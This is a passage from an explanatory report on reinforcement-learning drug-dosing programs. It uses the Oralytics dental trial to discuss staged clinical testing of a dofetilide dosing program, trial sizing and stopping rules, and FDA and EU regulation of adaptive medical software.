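Researchers at the University of Louisville planned a randomised trial of reinforcement learning for warfarin, registered as NCT03962400. MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*, describes a single-centre study in which either a health-care provider or the program would set each patient's dose for six months. The main outcome was to be the share of time with the INR in range. The trial appeared on the registry in May 2019 and is now listed as withdrawn. According to the entry, the expected funding never arrived. The researchers never applied for ethics approval or enrolled a patient, so the trial produced no evidence on whether the program was safe or would have worked.

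There is no known prospective trial of reinforcement learning for dofetilide, sotalol or any other antiarrhythmic. Syfrah's *Reinforcement Learning*, a partial list of registered trials, contains four that name reinforcement learning as the treatment under test. Only one of these, the warfarin trial, is about dosing a heart or clotting drug. In 2019, Levy and colleagues proposed a prospective study of dofetilide, but no results from such a study are known.

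### A program that learned during its trial

Frost and colleagues counted only offline methods, but programs have also learned online from people, mostly by choosing which messages to send them. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe Oralytics, which encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each had a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors.

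The program worked as follows:

1. Twice a day for 70 days, it decided whether to send each person a prompt before brushing.
2. It made the choice at random, but the probability of a prompt depended on its estimate of how much a prompt would help. This is a modified form of Thompson sampling.
3. The toothbrush measured how well the person brushed. The reward combined this with an allowance for the prompt's later effects, since people who get too many prompts may start to ignore them.
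4. Every Sunday, the program updated its estimates using data from everyone in the trial so far.

The researchers registered the learning method in advance and did not change it during the trial, although its estimates changed every week. Other scientists could therefore know what the researchers had tested.

An automated monitoring system checked for faults, and the team had planned a response to each. If a phone failed to fetch the latest schedule of prompts, it used the previous one. If the program couldn't make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. The program left damaged data out of the next update. Even so, an engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven participants.

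Exploration was acceptable in this trial because a wrong decision meant only an unwanted or missing reminder. The table compares the trial with dofetilide loading.

| | Oralytics | Dofetilide loading |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result of a bad decision | An unwanted or missing reminder | Torsades |
| Decisions per person | 140 | About 6 |
| When the result is known | After the next brushing | QTc within three hours, torsades perhaps days later |
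| If the program fails | Use the old schedule or choose at random | Withhold the dose and call a doctor |
| Fixed limits | Two harmless actions | The label's limits, enforced by a shield |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of the software | Continuous ECG in hospital |

A hospital can provide the last two features, and it would monitor patients much more closely than the dental trial did. But the actions could still cause harm, and the important outcome would still be rare. Oralytics made about 11,000 decisions and could learn from nearly all of them within a day. Among 79 patients on dofetilide, there would probably be at most one case of torsades.

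If its software fails, Oralytics can choose between its two actions at random because both are safe. For a patient on dofetilide, there may be no dose that is safe to choose at random, so a hospital needs a doctor available whenever the program is running.

### A staged path to the bedside

A dofetilide program would therefore need to learn offline and reach patients in stages, as RL-DITR did. Each stage can detect different problems.

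In a silent run, the program receives live data and records its recommendations, but staff don't see them and doctors dose as usual. This tests whether the program works with real hospital data, including late ECGs, missing potassium results and drugs entered under unfamiliar names. A silent run with 300 patients would produce about 1,800 recommendations. If somebody checks them all, then by the 3/*n* rule the run would probably reveal any fault that affects more than one in 600.

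Silent running can also test forecasts. If the program predicts a QTc of 490 ms after a dose that the doctor then gives, the next ECG shows how accurate the prediction was. When the program and the doctor choose different doses, the forecast for the program's dose can't be checked this way, and these are the decisions where the program might do better or worse than current practice.

**Recommendations with approval.** Doctors now see each recommendation and accept or reject it, while the shield stays active. Researchers learn whether doctors understand the advice and why they reject it, and get the first results for doses that doctors wouldn't otherwise have chosen. They would need to record every rejection, because rejections may reveal dangers that the designers missed.

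The doctors using RL-DITR adopted more of its plans on the second review, but this increase is hard to interpret because they may have become less critical.

**A randomised trial with stopping rules.** Chance assigns each patient either to doctors using the program or to the usual procedure. In Levy and colleagues' records, about 88% of patients went home on dofetilide. Suppose that researchers hope to raise this to 93%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need about 535 patients in each group:

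n = 2.8² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 535

At the label's rate of 0.8%, each group would have about four cases of torsades. The trial could show that more patients went home on the drug, but it could easily miss a doubling of torsades, the most serious harm. Detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% would take about 2,900 patients per group.

A stopping rule would protect patients against larger increases. For example, the investigators could pause the trial if three of the first 100 patients in the program's group have torsades.

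| True rate of torsades | Chance that the trial pauses |
|---|---|
| 0.8% (the label's rate) | 5% |
| 1.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 77% |

The rule would probably catch a fivefold increase but would usually miss a doubling. A second rule based on the share of patients whose QTc passes 500 ms could give an earlier warning, because that happens far more often. It would need to allow for the fact that the program might keep more patients at 495 ms, who wouldn't count toward that share.

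The program must stay the same throughout the trial, so that the result applies to a single version.

After the trial, the hospital uses the tested version, which stays locked, and keeps recording what happens. The developers may train a new version on this data, but the hospital does not use it to treat patients until it has passed its own tests, starting with another silent run. Staff can return to the old version if the new one performs badly.

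Long-term monitoring can detect problems that a trial would miss. For example, if a hospital replaces its ECG machines and the new ones measure the QTc 10 ms shorter, the program may start giving higher doses. Rare harms also become measurable as hospitals combine their results, since 10,000 patients would have about 80 cases of torsades at the rate given on the drug's label. But monitoring without a comparison group can't easily distinguish the effect of an update from the effect of a change in the patients, so a major update may need another randomised trial.

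### US rules for dosing software

In the United States, the first legal question is whether the program counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
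3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A dofetilide program that measured the QTc from the ECG itself would fail the first condition. If a nurse entered the QTc instead, the program might meet that condition, but the fourth would still be difficult to meet. A doctor can check a rule that lowers the dose when the QTc has risen by more than 15%, but a Q-value from a neural network is much harder to check, especially when the next dose is due. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but the four conditions are part of the statute and still apply.

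A learned dosing program for dofetilide would therefore probably count as a medical device. Because a wrong dose can kill, researchers would probably need the FDA's permission, in addition to an ethics board's, before starting a trial in which the program influenced treatment.

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that its makers expect to retrain. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan has three parts, illustrated here for a dofetilide program:

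- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer may retrain the program once a year on records from additional hospitals. The inputs, the permitted doses and the shield stay the same.
- **The method for making and testing them.** Each new version must match or beat the old one on patients excluded from training, including patients with poor kidney function. If it fails, the manufacturer doesn't release it.
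- **An assessment of their effects.** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests would control those risks.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Extending the program to sotalol, or to patients at home, would change its intended use and normally require a new review. The guidance also covers software that updates automatically, but each change still has to pass the agreed tests. That would be hard for a program that alters its Q-values after every dose, so the plan suits locked updates much better.

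### European rules and the postponed AI Act

The European Union already regulates dosing software under its Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, and a dofetilide program would probably fall into that class. An outside body must assess software in this class before the manufacturer can sell it.

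The EU's AI Act will add further duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the danger that people will rely too readily on a system's output.

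These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes that the provider describes in advance and that form part of the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. This resembles the American plan. Until the duties take effect, a dosing program remains subject to the device rules, which require the manufacturer to get the outside body's approval for changes that could affect the safety or performance of a device in the highest risk class.
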